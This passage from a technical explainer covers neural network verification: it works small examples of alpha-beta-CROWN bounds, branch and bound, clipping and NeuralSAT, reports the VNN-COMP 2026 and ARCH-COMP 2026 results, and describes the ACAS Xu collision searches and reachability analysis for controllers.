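To keep track of the shared x, a verifier can enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. (Here u is a limit on z, not the controller's action.) Only an unstable ReLU, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs an approximation, because the others are already linear. Li and colleagues give the lines that alpha-beta-CROWN uses, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign:

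αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies below it between those points. The lower line passes through the kink at 0, and the verifier can set the line's slope α.

For p, the limits −0.5 and 1.5 give the upper line 0.75(z + 0.5), which equals 0.75x + 0.75. For q, the lower line is α(x − 0.5). To bound c from above, the verifier replaces p with its upper line and q, which has a minus sign, with its lower line:

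c ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − α(x − 0.5) − 0.5 = (0.75 − α)x + 0.25 + 0.5α.

For x from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most |0.75 − α| + 0.25 + 0.5α.

| Lower slope α | Upper bound on c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.75 the terms in x cancel, which gives the best bound, 0.625. Slopes of 0 and 1 give bounds no better than interval arithmetic does. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes, which are the "alpha" in its name, by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that improve the bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so the bound is still correct if tuning stops early, though it may be loose.

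No slope brings the bound down to the true maximum of 0.5, because there are gaps between the lines and the ReLU. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), or 0.375 for p. This gap shrinks to 0 as either limit approaches 0, so a ReLU that is barely unstable loosens the bound only a little.

### Many layers

In a deeper network, alpha-beta-CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. The verifier replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight and on whether the verifier is computing an upper or a lower bound. This leaves a weighted sum of that layer's ReLU inputs, each of which is a weighted sum of the ReLUs one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs are left.

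The result is a single linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true output (or never falls below it, for an upper bound). Its minimum over a box of inputs occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If the property is "the output is positive" and this minimum is positive, the property holds on the whole box. Because the substitutions keep track of the coefficients, effects that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound, instead of adding up as they do with intervals.

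Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in one such pass to that of computing a gradient, a routine step in training. But the lines for a ReLU depend on its limits l and u, so the verifier first needs bounds on every hidden node. The tightest bounds come from running the same backward pass once for each hidden node, treating that node as the output. In a large network, this takes most of the running time.

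Besides ReLUs, the method works for any function that a verifier can enclose between linear bounds, including sine, tanh, division and the product of two variables. The same calculation can therefore handle both the network and the equations of the plant.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the query and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For the small controller, one split on q is enough.

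- If q is active, x is at least 0.5, so p is active too. Then c = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5 exactly.
- If q is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and c = p − 0.5. The input of p now lies between −0.5 and 1, so p is at most 1 and c is at most 0.5.

Both parts give 0.5, the exact maximum. In the second part p is still unstable, but the verifier doesn't need to split on it because the bound is already tight enough. The main saving over a search through cases is that a branch ends as soon as its bounds settle the property, however many ReLUs are still unstable.

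The verifier can also split the input box, for instance by halving one variable's range. Smaller boxes have fewer unstable ReLUs and tighter lines. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which variable to split. The simpler rule picks the variable with the longest side. The other multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and picks the variable with the largest product, because it has the most influence on the bound. The calculations for each box are independent, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason why alpha-beta-CROWN scales better than SMT and mixed-integer solvers, which make little use of such hardware.

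On a control problem, the verifier typically starts by searching for a violation, following the gradient from many starting points towards inputs that make the property fail. If it finds none, it makes one bounding pass without any splits. If that pass is inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

The 2026 competition results give some idea of how much the last stage contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately stops after the second stage. Ladner and colleagues report that on the ACAS Xu benchmark, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 139.

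### Getting more out of each split

A split helps more if the verifier uses it to tighten bounds throughout the network. In the branch where q is inactive, the exact bound of 0.5 depended on a recomputed upper limit for the input of p. Recomputing the bounds on every hidden node after every split is too slow for large networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 nodes, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. A full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, and a search may involve many thousands of subproblems. Earlier implementations therefore computed the hidden bounds once, at the start, and afterwards improved only the bound on the output.

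For the small controller, this means that p keeps its old upper line, 0.75x + 0.75. With q = 0, the bound is c ≤ 0.75x + 0.25, which reaches 1 at x = 1. But x = 1 doesn't belong to this branch, where x is at most 0.5. The "beta" part of alpha-beta-CROWN brings that fact back into the calculation. For any β ≥ 0, the term β(0.5 − x) is never negative within the branch, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

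c ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 + β(0.5 − x).

With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.625. The verifier tunes β the same way it tunes the slopes. The bound still isn't 0.5, because the line for p was drawn for values of x up to 1.

Zhou and colleagues close this gap by applying the constraint to the inputs. Their faster method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the constraint. In this example, the box shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5]. The verifier already has a linear function of the inputs that bounds each hidden node, so it only needs to re-evaluate these functions on the smaller box. The input of p is then at most 1, and the bound on c drops to 0.5. For the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable nodes, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

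With more than one input, a box may fit the allowed region poorly. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and a split adds the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping cuts both ranges to [0, 0.5], but x1 + x2 can still reach 1 on that box. The second method, complete clipping, applies the constraint itself when it bounds each hidden node, so it finds the true maximum of 0.5. With a single constraint, this requires choosing one multiplier like β. The best value is always either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the program can sort these values and pick the best without a general solver. With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with the commercial solver Gurobi, which they stopped after ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their method took 0.0028 seconds, with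 similar accuracy.

The output bound can also shrink the box. Suppose the goal is to prove that c is at most 0.6. With a lower slope of 0.5, the bound from the first pass is c ≤ 0.25x + 0.5, which already proves the property for every x up to 0.4. Only the range from 0.4 to 1 remains. Since p is always active there, a lower slope of 1 for q gives c ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof without a split.

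Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% in the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tried. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a more typical figure from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, a reduction of over 50% in problem size and running time for one family of control problems.

Alpha-beta-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real input satisfies but that the separate lines for each ReLU leave out. In the small controller, a cutting plane can express the fact that p is active whenever q is. The verifier's BICCOS component infers such inequalities from the branch-and-bound search.

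### The same bounds inside an SMT search

Plain branch and bound does not record why a branch failed, so it can reach the same contradiction again in another branch. Clause learning avoids this repeated work.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which adds clause learning to a search based on bounds. NeuralSAT is built on DPLL(T), the standard design of modern SMT solvers, in which a Boolean search chooses the cases and a separate theory solver checks whether they satisfy the arithmetic constraints. NeuralSAT uses one Boolean variable per ReLU to represent whether it is active or inactive, and its theory solver uses linear programming and bound propagation.

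They demonstrate it on a network with two ReLUs:

- a = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = −a + b − 1

The property is that y ≤ 0 for all x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from −2 to 2, so the solver searches those ranges for an input with y > 0.

| Step | Cases fixed so far | Bound on y | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | at most 1 | inconclusive, so the solver tries b inactive |
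| 2 | b inactive | at most −1 | no violation here, so the solver learns the clause "b is active" |
| 3 | b active | at most 0.5 | inconclusive, but the input of a is at least 0.5, so a is active |
| 4 | a and b active | at most −0.5 | no violation, and no choice left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT |

At step 4 both ReLUs are active, so the network is linear, with y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3. The maximum of y is at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The solver did not need to split on a, because the bounds at step 3 had already fixed it.

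A search can spend a long time on bad early choices, so NeuralSAT occasionally restarts, dropping its choices but keeping the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let it solve 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark. They argue that Reluplex gave up much of this benefit by handling the ReLU cases inside the theory solver, where the Boolean search couldn't learn clauses from them. NeuralSAT also did much better than the version of Marabou available at the time, which used bounds but not clause learning. But the early prototype came second to alpha-beta-CROWN on competition benchmarks, so clause learning alone did not make up for the other tool's advantages.

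### Which of these tools are SMT solvers

NeuralSAT is an SMT solver in the strict sense because it pairs a Boolean search with a theory solver. Reluplex and Marabou belong to the same family. Alpha-beta-CROWN is not an SMT solver, and neither are Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third in the 2026 competition. All three use bounds and splitting. Much of the progress in checking larger networks therefore comes from tools that are not SMT solvers.

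The difference affects only how a tool searches. An UNSAT answer based on sound bounds proves as much as one from an SMT solver. The competition's original language for properties was a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts properties that join several inequalities with "and" and "or". It rewrites them as a list of clauses and proves each clause separately.

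### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and the organisers presented the results of the seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools competed on cloud machines of equal cost, and each query had its own time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and received none for a timeout. On each benchmark, the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool received 100. The main track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

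| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes with branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | SMT search (DPLL(T)) with bounds |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | star sets |
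| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | zonotopes with splitting |

Zonotopes and star sets can also enclose all the values that a layer can take. A zonotope is the shape produced by applying a linear map to a box, and a star set is a zonotope with added linear constraints.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, a new tool, over two months. It solved only 56 fewer queries than the winner and received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track. NeuralSAT would have come third without its penalties, which wiped out its points on two benchmarks.

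Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every ACAS Xu query within the time limit. For the property about a distant, much slower intruder, alpha-beta-CROWN usually took about two seconds per network, whereas Reluplex averaged almost three hours in 2017. Newer hardware can explain only part of this speedup of several thousand times.

The winner left 209 queries without a correct answer, and 190 of them came from five benchmarks with image classifiers:

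- ViT, small vision transformers (a network design that weighs every patch of an image against the others): 77 of 200
- CIFAR-100, networks that sort photographs into 100 classes: 40 of 200
- CORA, fully connected networks with a short time limit: 28 of 180
- TinyImageNet, a network that sorts photographs into 200 classes: 23 of 200
- challenging certified training, networks that their designers trained to be easier to verify: 22 of 60

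In a typical query of this kind, the verifier must prove that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. For the ViT benchmark, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another entrant, ACT, returned UNSAT for all 200 ViT queries, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. An UNSAT answer counts as correct under the rules unless another tool finds a counterexample, so it is hard to know how far to trust ACT's result. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with most or all weights restricted to +1 and −1, the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

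These rates are a poor guide to how hard an ordinary query is, because the benchmark designers selected for difficulty. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT benchmark, removed images where a standard attack succeeds and images where a simple bounding pass is enough. The benchmark on certified training deliberately includes 18 queries that alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Before selecting queries, its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran the verifier on 10,000 images for each of the six networks, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%.

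### Changes since 2025

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks for a maximum of 1,600 points. Kaulen and colleagues report 1,566.9 points for alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1,228.4 for PyRAT. The winner took about 98% of the available points in both years. Scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so they don't measure whether the field as a whole has advanced.

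The share of queries solved on the same benchmark is more informative, but the comparison is still rough because the organisers changed some queries between the two years. The table gives the shares for alpha-beta-CROWN, ordered by the size of the largest network in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
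| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 100% |

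The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100, where NeuralSAT also improved from 56% to 68.5% and PyRAT from 43% to 59.5%. There was no progress on the vision transformers. Network sizes still ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

Network size alone does not determine how hard the queries in the table are. The verifier solved every query on a network with 138 million parameters but failed on almost two fifths of the queries for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The contrast is larger for PyRAT, which settled 15 of the 18 queries on the 138-million-parameter network but only 8 of 80 on a 275-parameter network from a problem about keeping a small drone stable.

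The number of unstable ReLUs matters more, as does how far their inputs range on either side of 0. A stable ReLU is linear, so it adds no error and never needs a split, and a network can have millions of them with little extra computation. The VGG-16 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. When only one pixel can vary, and only slightly, most ReLUs are likely to stay on the same side of 0. The test also had only 18 queries, with time limits averaging 20 minutes each. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that such a network is robust to large changes.

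The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed it, take a network and a property and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A simple identity shows that this is possible. If a ReLU is always active, it passes on its input z unchanged, and for any constant k,

z = k + ReLU(z − k) − ReLU(k − z).

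If k lies strictly inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. This gives the verifier more work, although the function, the property and the input set are unchanged. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 77.7% of these queries and PyRAT settled 35.0%. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all the queries, but the selection was smaller and the time limit for the rewritten networks was three times the original.

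Training also changes the number of unstable ReLUs. In certified training, the designer computes bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalises loose bounds. The bounds vary smoothly with the weights, so training can follow their gradient. The six networks behind the certified-training benchmark show this effect. The table lists the four that classify CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer.

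| Network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The networks trained for the larger changes caused far fewer timeouts, even though larger changes widen every bound and should make verification harder. This is probably because the harsher training left fewer unstable ReLUs. That training also lowered accuracy by more than 26 percentage points. Width made a large difference at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. At 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the narrow one, but its certified accuracy is lower, partly because the verifier timed out more often.

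Splitting the input box works better when a network has fewer inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so halving every side of a box gives 2^5 = 32 smaller boxes, each with tighter bounds. Doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs would give 2^3072 boxes, so for images verifiers split on ReLUs instead. The lattice and image-generator networks have only 2 and 5 inputs, which helps explain why they are easy to verify for their size, at up to 68 million parameters. Many weights in the lattice networks are also zero.

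Controllers often have few inputs, which makes them better candidates for verification than their parameter counts suggest. The control benchmarks in the competition have between two and six inputs. One of them, cersyve, checks safety certificates for nine control tasks. Another, LinearizeNN, covers a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers attached an image generator to the front of the controller, and the combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Nine of the thirteen tools settled all 60 queries. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the given input ranges, but not real camera images that the generator cannot reproduce.

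## Checking the closed loop for a fixed number of steps

A proof about one ACAS Xu network covers a single advisory, but a collision results from a minute or more of advisories, with both aircraft moving between them. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes a car that approaches an obstacle too fast. The car hasn't hit anything, so its current state is safe, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The paper calls the set of all such states the losing set. In the small loop from the first section, the losing set consists of every state beyond 2.5 in either direction. Any mistake happened before the loop entered this set, so checking the controller's action inside the set does not reveal it.

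A verifier therefore has to follow whole runs of the closed loop. The most direct proofs do this for a fixed number of steps.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions for all valid speeds and angles. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's operating range. Most encounters never come near a collision, so they started from the collisions and worked backward.

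The same search can be done by hand on the small loop. The unsafe states on one side are those above 3, where the controller outputs −0.5. The loop can reach them in one step only from a state above 3.5/1.2, or about 2.917, in two steps only from above 2.847, and in three only from above 2.789. These thresholds keep falling toward 2.5 without reaching it, so the search never reaches the starting states, which end at 1, and never stops by itself. The aircraft search could in theory also run forever, but Bak and Tran did not observe this.

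A network with 300 ReLUs is much harder to run backward than a clipped line. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by changing the system slightly. They round the state to a grid before it enters the network, so all states in one grid cell lead to the same advisory, and the program can find that advisory by running the network once. The search then goes as follows:

1. Take a set of states, together with the advisory that the ownship followed during the last second.
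2. Compute the set of states one second earlier. For a fixed advisory the equations of motion are linear, so this step is exact.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps the earlier set, and keep the cells where it issues that advisory. Do this for each of the five networks that could have been in use.
4. Repeat from the remaining cells until none are left or one of them lies entirely outside the operating range. In the second case, the rounded system has a path from a valid start to a collision.

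With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, covering all the collisions took 1,267,200 pieces. The program usually found a collision path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting points on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second and the ownship at 140. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. In a more worrying encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. But the networks order a right turn and keep the ownship turning for almost a minute, which brings it back into that path. The distance shrinks to 254 feet. Without the system, the aircraft would have missed each other. A statistic that compares the number of collisions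 with and without the system can look good even if the system causes collisions like this one.

A third encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Late in the encounter, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same physical direction but very different inputs to the network, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision.

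Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for fast ownships, with speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid, their program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision that also occurs in the original system. The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks, and rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Bak and Tran suggest that designers could keep the rounding in the deployed system, which would then behave like a large lookup table.

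For comparison, they simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, so most of the converging batches had none. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882.

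### One copy of the loop per step

An SMT solver can search for a violating run directly. In bounded model checking, the engineer writes out the constraints for the network and the plant once for every step and asks whether any run breaks the safety property within k steps:

- x_0 is a starting state
- u_t = π(x_t) and x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), for every t from 0 to k − 1
- at least one of x_1, …, x_k is unsafe

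For three steps of the small loop, the query has four states, three actions and six ReLUs. The solver returns UNSAT, so no run leaves the safe range within three steps. A SAT answer would have given a complete run from the starting state to an unsafe one.

The query is exact because the same variable x_t appears in the constraints for the network and for the plant, but it is also large. Encoding ten seconds of a single ACAS Xu network takes 3,000 ReLUs, and the query would also have to describe the switching between networks and the conversion of positions into angles.

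An UNSAT answer applies only to the chosen number of steps. Suppose the small loop could start anywhere up to |x| = 2.6. The lean grows slowly at first, from 2.6 to 2.62 to 2.644. A query for eight steps returns UNSAT because the largest state is only 2.93, but on the ninth step it reaches 3.016.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the loop ever reaches a given state when the number of steps is unlimited. In their proof, the plant passes the action on as the next state. The state consists of the current line number of a simple program and the values of its two counters. A ReLU network with six hidden layers executes one line of the program each time it runs, so the loop reaches a certain state if and only if the program stops. Two counters are enough to simulate any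 computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

The problem is easier for a fixed number of steps. If linear constraints describe the starting set, a ReLU network maps it to finitely many pieces that linear constraints also describe. If the plant has the same property, a program can compute exactly which states the system can reach after any given number of steps. It can check one step, then two, and so on, and will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it may run forever on a safe system.

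*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer et al., 2015) applies bounded model checking to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network contains exponentials and the plant contains sines and cosines, so the paper uses iSAT3, one of the few SMT solvers that can handle such functions. iSAT3 stores an interval for each variable and narrows the intervals until it finds a contradiction or can make no more progress.

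The controller acts every 20 milliseconds. The existing simulation code divided each period into ten smaller steps, which became more than 400 constraints. Within the 900-second limit, iSAT3 could check a simple property for three control steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion, and a harder property for only two. Most of the solver's effort went into intermediate results, because the three-step query created 187,804 variables inside the solver.

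Scheibler and colleagues then added functions to iSAT3 that compute intervals for the whole network and the whole plant at once. This left five important variables per step: the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole, and the force. The three-step query took 0.4 seconds instead of 660, and the solver checked the simple property for 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, in 75 seconds.

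For the simple property, the solver mostly calculates forward from a given range of states to find which states the loop can reach. The harder property is whether the loop can reach a particular set of states. Checking it requires reasoning from the network's output back to its input, and the longest reported query for this property covers ten steps. Intervals also tend to widen over many operations, and the 500-step query needed numbers with 1,024 bits of precision. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that their method handles only small numbers of steps and very basic safety properties. The answers apply only to the approximated equations of motion, since the query does not include the approximation error. Later tools such as whiRL pass queries of this kind to solvers with built-in support for ReLUs.

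### Enclosing every state the loop can reach

Most tools for closed loops instead compute reachable sets. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The tool takes the set of starting states and computes a set containing every action the network can output for them. It then computes where the plant can go from those states under those actions until the next decision, and repeats the process from the resulting set. If the plant moves in continuous time, the tool also encloses the states between decisions, which a check once per step would miss.

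If the enclosures never touch an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that number of steps. If they do, the system may still be safe, because the enclosures can contain states that the loop never reaches. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore uses only two answers, PROVEN and UNKNOWN, and stresses that UNKNOWN carries no information about safety.

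In the small loop, an enclosure can become useless within three steps. The starting states run from −1 to 1, and the actions from −0.5 to 0.5. If the tool keeps only these two ranges, it has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, which gives a next state of 1.7, even though the actual controller never applies a positive action at x = 1. Repeating the calculation gives 1.2 × 1.7 + 0.5 = 2.54 and then 3.548, which is beyond the safe limit of 3.

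| Step | Largest true lean | x and u treated as independent | u bounded by lines in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.54 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 3.548 | 0.068 |

The error comes entirely from losing the connection between the state and the action. A tighter bound on the network's output would not help, because the range from −0.5 to 0.5 is already exact. According to Huang and colleagues, this lost connection is why attaching an output-range verifier to a plant analyser works poorly. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also reports that early combinations of existing tools often had large over-approximation errors.

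The last column uses the straight lines from bound propagation, which keep the connection between u and x. For x from −1 to 1, u is always within 0.25 of −0.75x. The next state, 1.2x + u, is therefore within 0.25 of 0.45x and cannot exceed 0.7. Drawing new lines for this smaller range lowers the bound to 0.34. Within that range, the controller outputs exactly −x, so the next bound is 0.068.

These bounds match the true values only because the loop is so simple. With two or more state variables, the shape of the enclosure matters too. For example, if a plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at every step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool replaces the set with such a box at every step, the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the true square after eight steps, when the square has returned to its starting position. *Automated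 Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) describes this build-up as the wrapping effect and adds that a network in the loop makes it worse. It proposes adapting the shape of the enclosure to the system.

Other tools use curved shapes. POLAR uses Taylor models, each of which consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the starting state, which preserves the connection between variables from one step to the next. The error interval can grow quickly as the Taylor model passes through the layers of a network, and in the worst case the method is no better than plain intervals. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, the shapes that result from applying polynomials to a box. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification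 using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) presents the method, which alternates between the network and the plant in the same way.

Wide sets cause a separate problem. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near the centre of a set, but for some functions it fails beyond a certain distance however many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar show this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. An enclosure based on a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is 30 million times too wide, and a higher degree makes it worse. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval instead of one point, give an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Smooth switches between control modes cause similar trouble, and the sharper the switch, the closer to the centre the Taylor polynomial fails. In their closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar turned some UNKNOWN answers into proofs by changing only the type of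 polynomial. The change made no difference on plants with purely polynomial equations.

A tool can also split the starting set and follow each part separately, just as a network verifier splits its input box. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, run these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. In one test, splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the running time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

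Long runs remained difficult. When extended to five times its original length, the calculation for a quadrotor with a neural network controller gave an infinitely large reachable set in 42% of the test cases. Splitting reduced this to 24%. In the cases that stayed finite, it also lowered the median volume from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of a sampled set, which underestimates the true set.

The number of state variables was less of an obstacle. Shen and Chou also analysed a group of six connected quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over two seconds of flight, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the sampled set, and the calculation took 0.2 seconds. However, the starting uncertainty was small, at 0.05 in each position and velocity.

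*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, and in its tests the combination outperformed existing methods for neural network controllers.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute reachable sets with polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models, while immrax uses intervals and polytopes. CROWN-Reach extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops.

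The controllers are much smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Most tasks last between 1 and 20 seconds, and the longest lasts 40. The table shows some of the harder tasks, with running times on the same hardware.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
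| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 second | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller, 6 seconds | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust controller, 6 seconds | proved in 2.3 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole, 10 seconds | proved in 227 s for a smaller starting set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | unknown | no result | unknown |

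The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller, which has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, must bring it to a given altitude and keep it close to that altitude. CORA proved that the controller does this without splitting the starting set, while CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 parts and took about a hundred times as long. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full starting set, but found a proof in ten seconds after its developers reduced the starting range of each position and velocity from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

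The two navigation controllers are the same size, and both steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. The designers trained the standard controller on individual states. They trained the robust controller on whole sets of states, so that small differences in the state would affect its actions less. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. A designer who wants a proof can therefore gain more from changing the training than from switching tools.

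The number of decisions also matters. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, and each can add to the error. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of the original, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most of the tools failed because the control steps are so frequent.

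Some of the proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. The specification requires safety for every acceleration that the pilot might choose in response. The tools instead used a fixed rule for choosing the acceleration, such as always taking the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of the four initial descent rates under the middle rule, and for one under the less favourable rule. They found violations in all the other cases. Immrax also changes the task by assuming that the controller updates its action continuously instead of holding it between decisions. Under this assumption, the controller for a single pendulum fails a specification that the other three tools proved.

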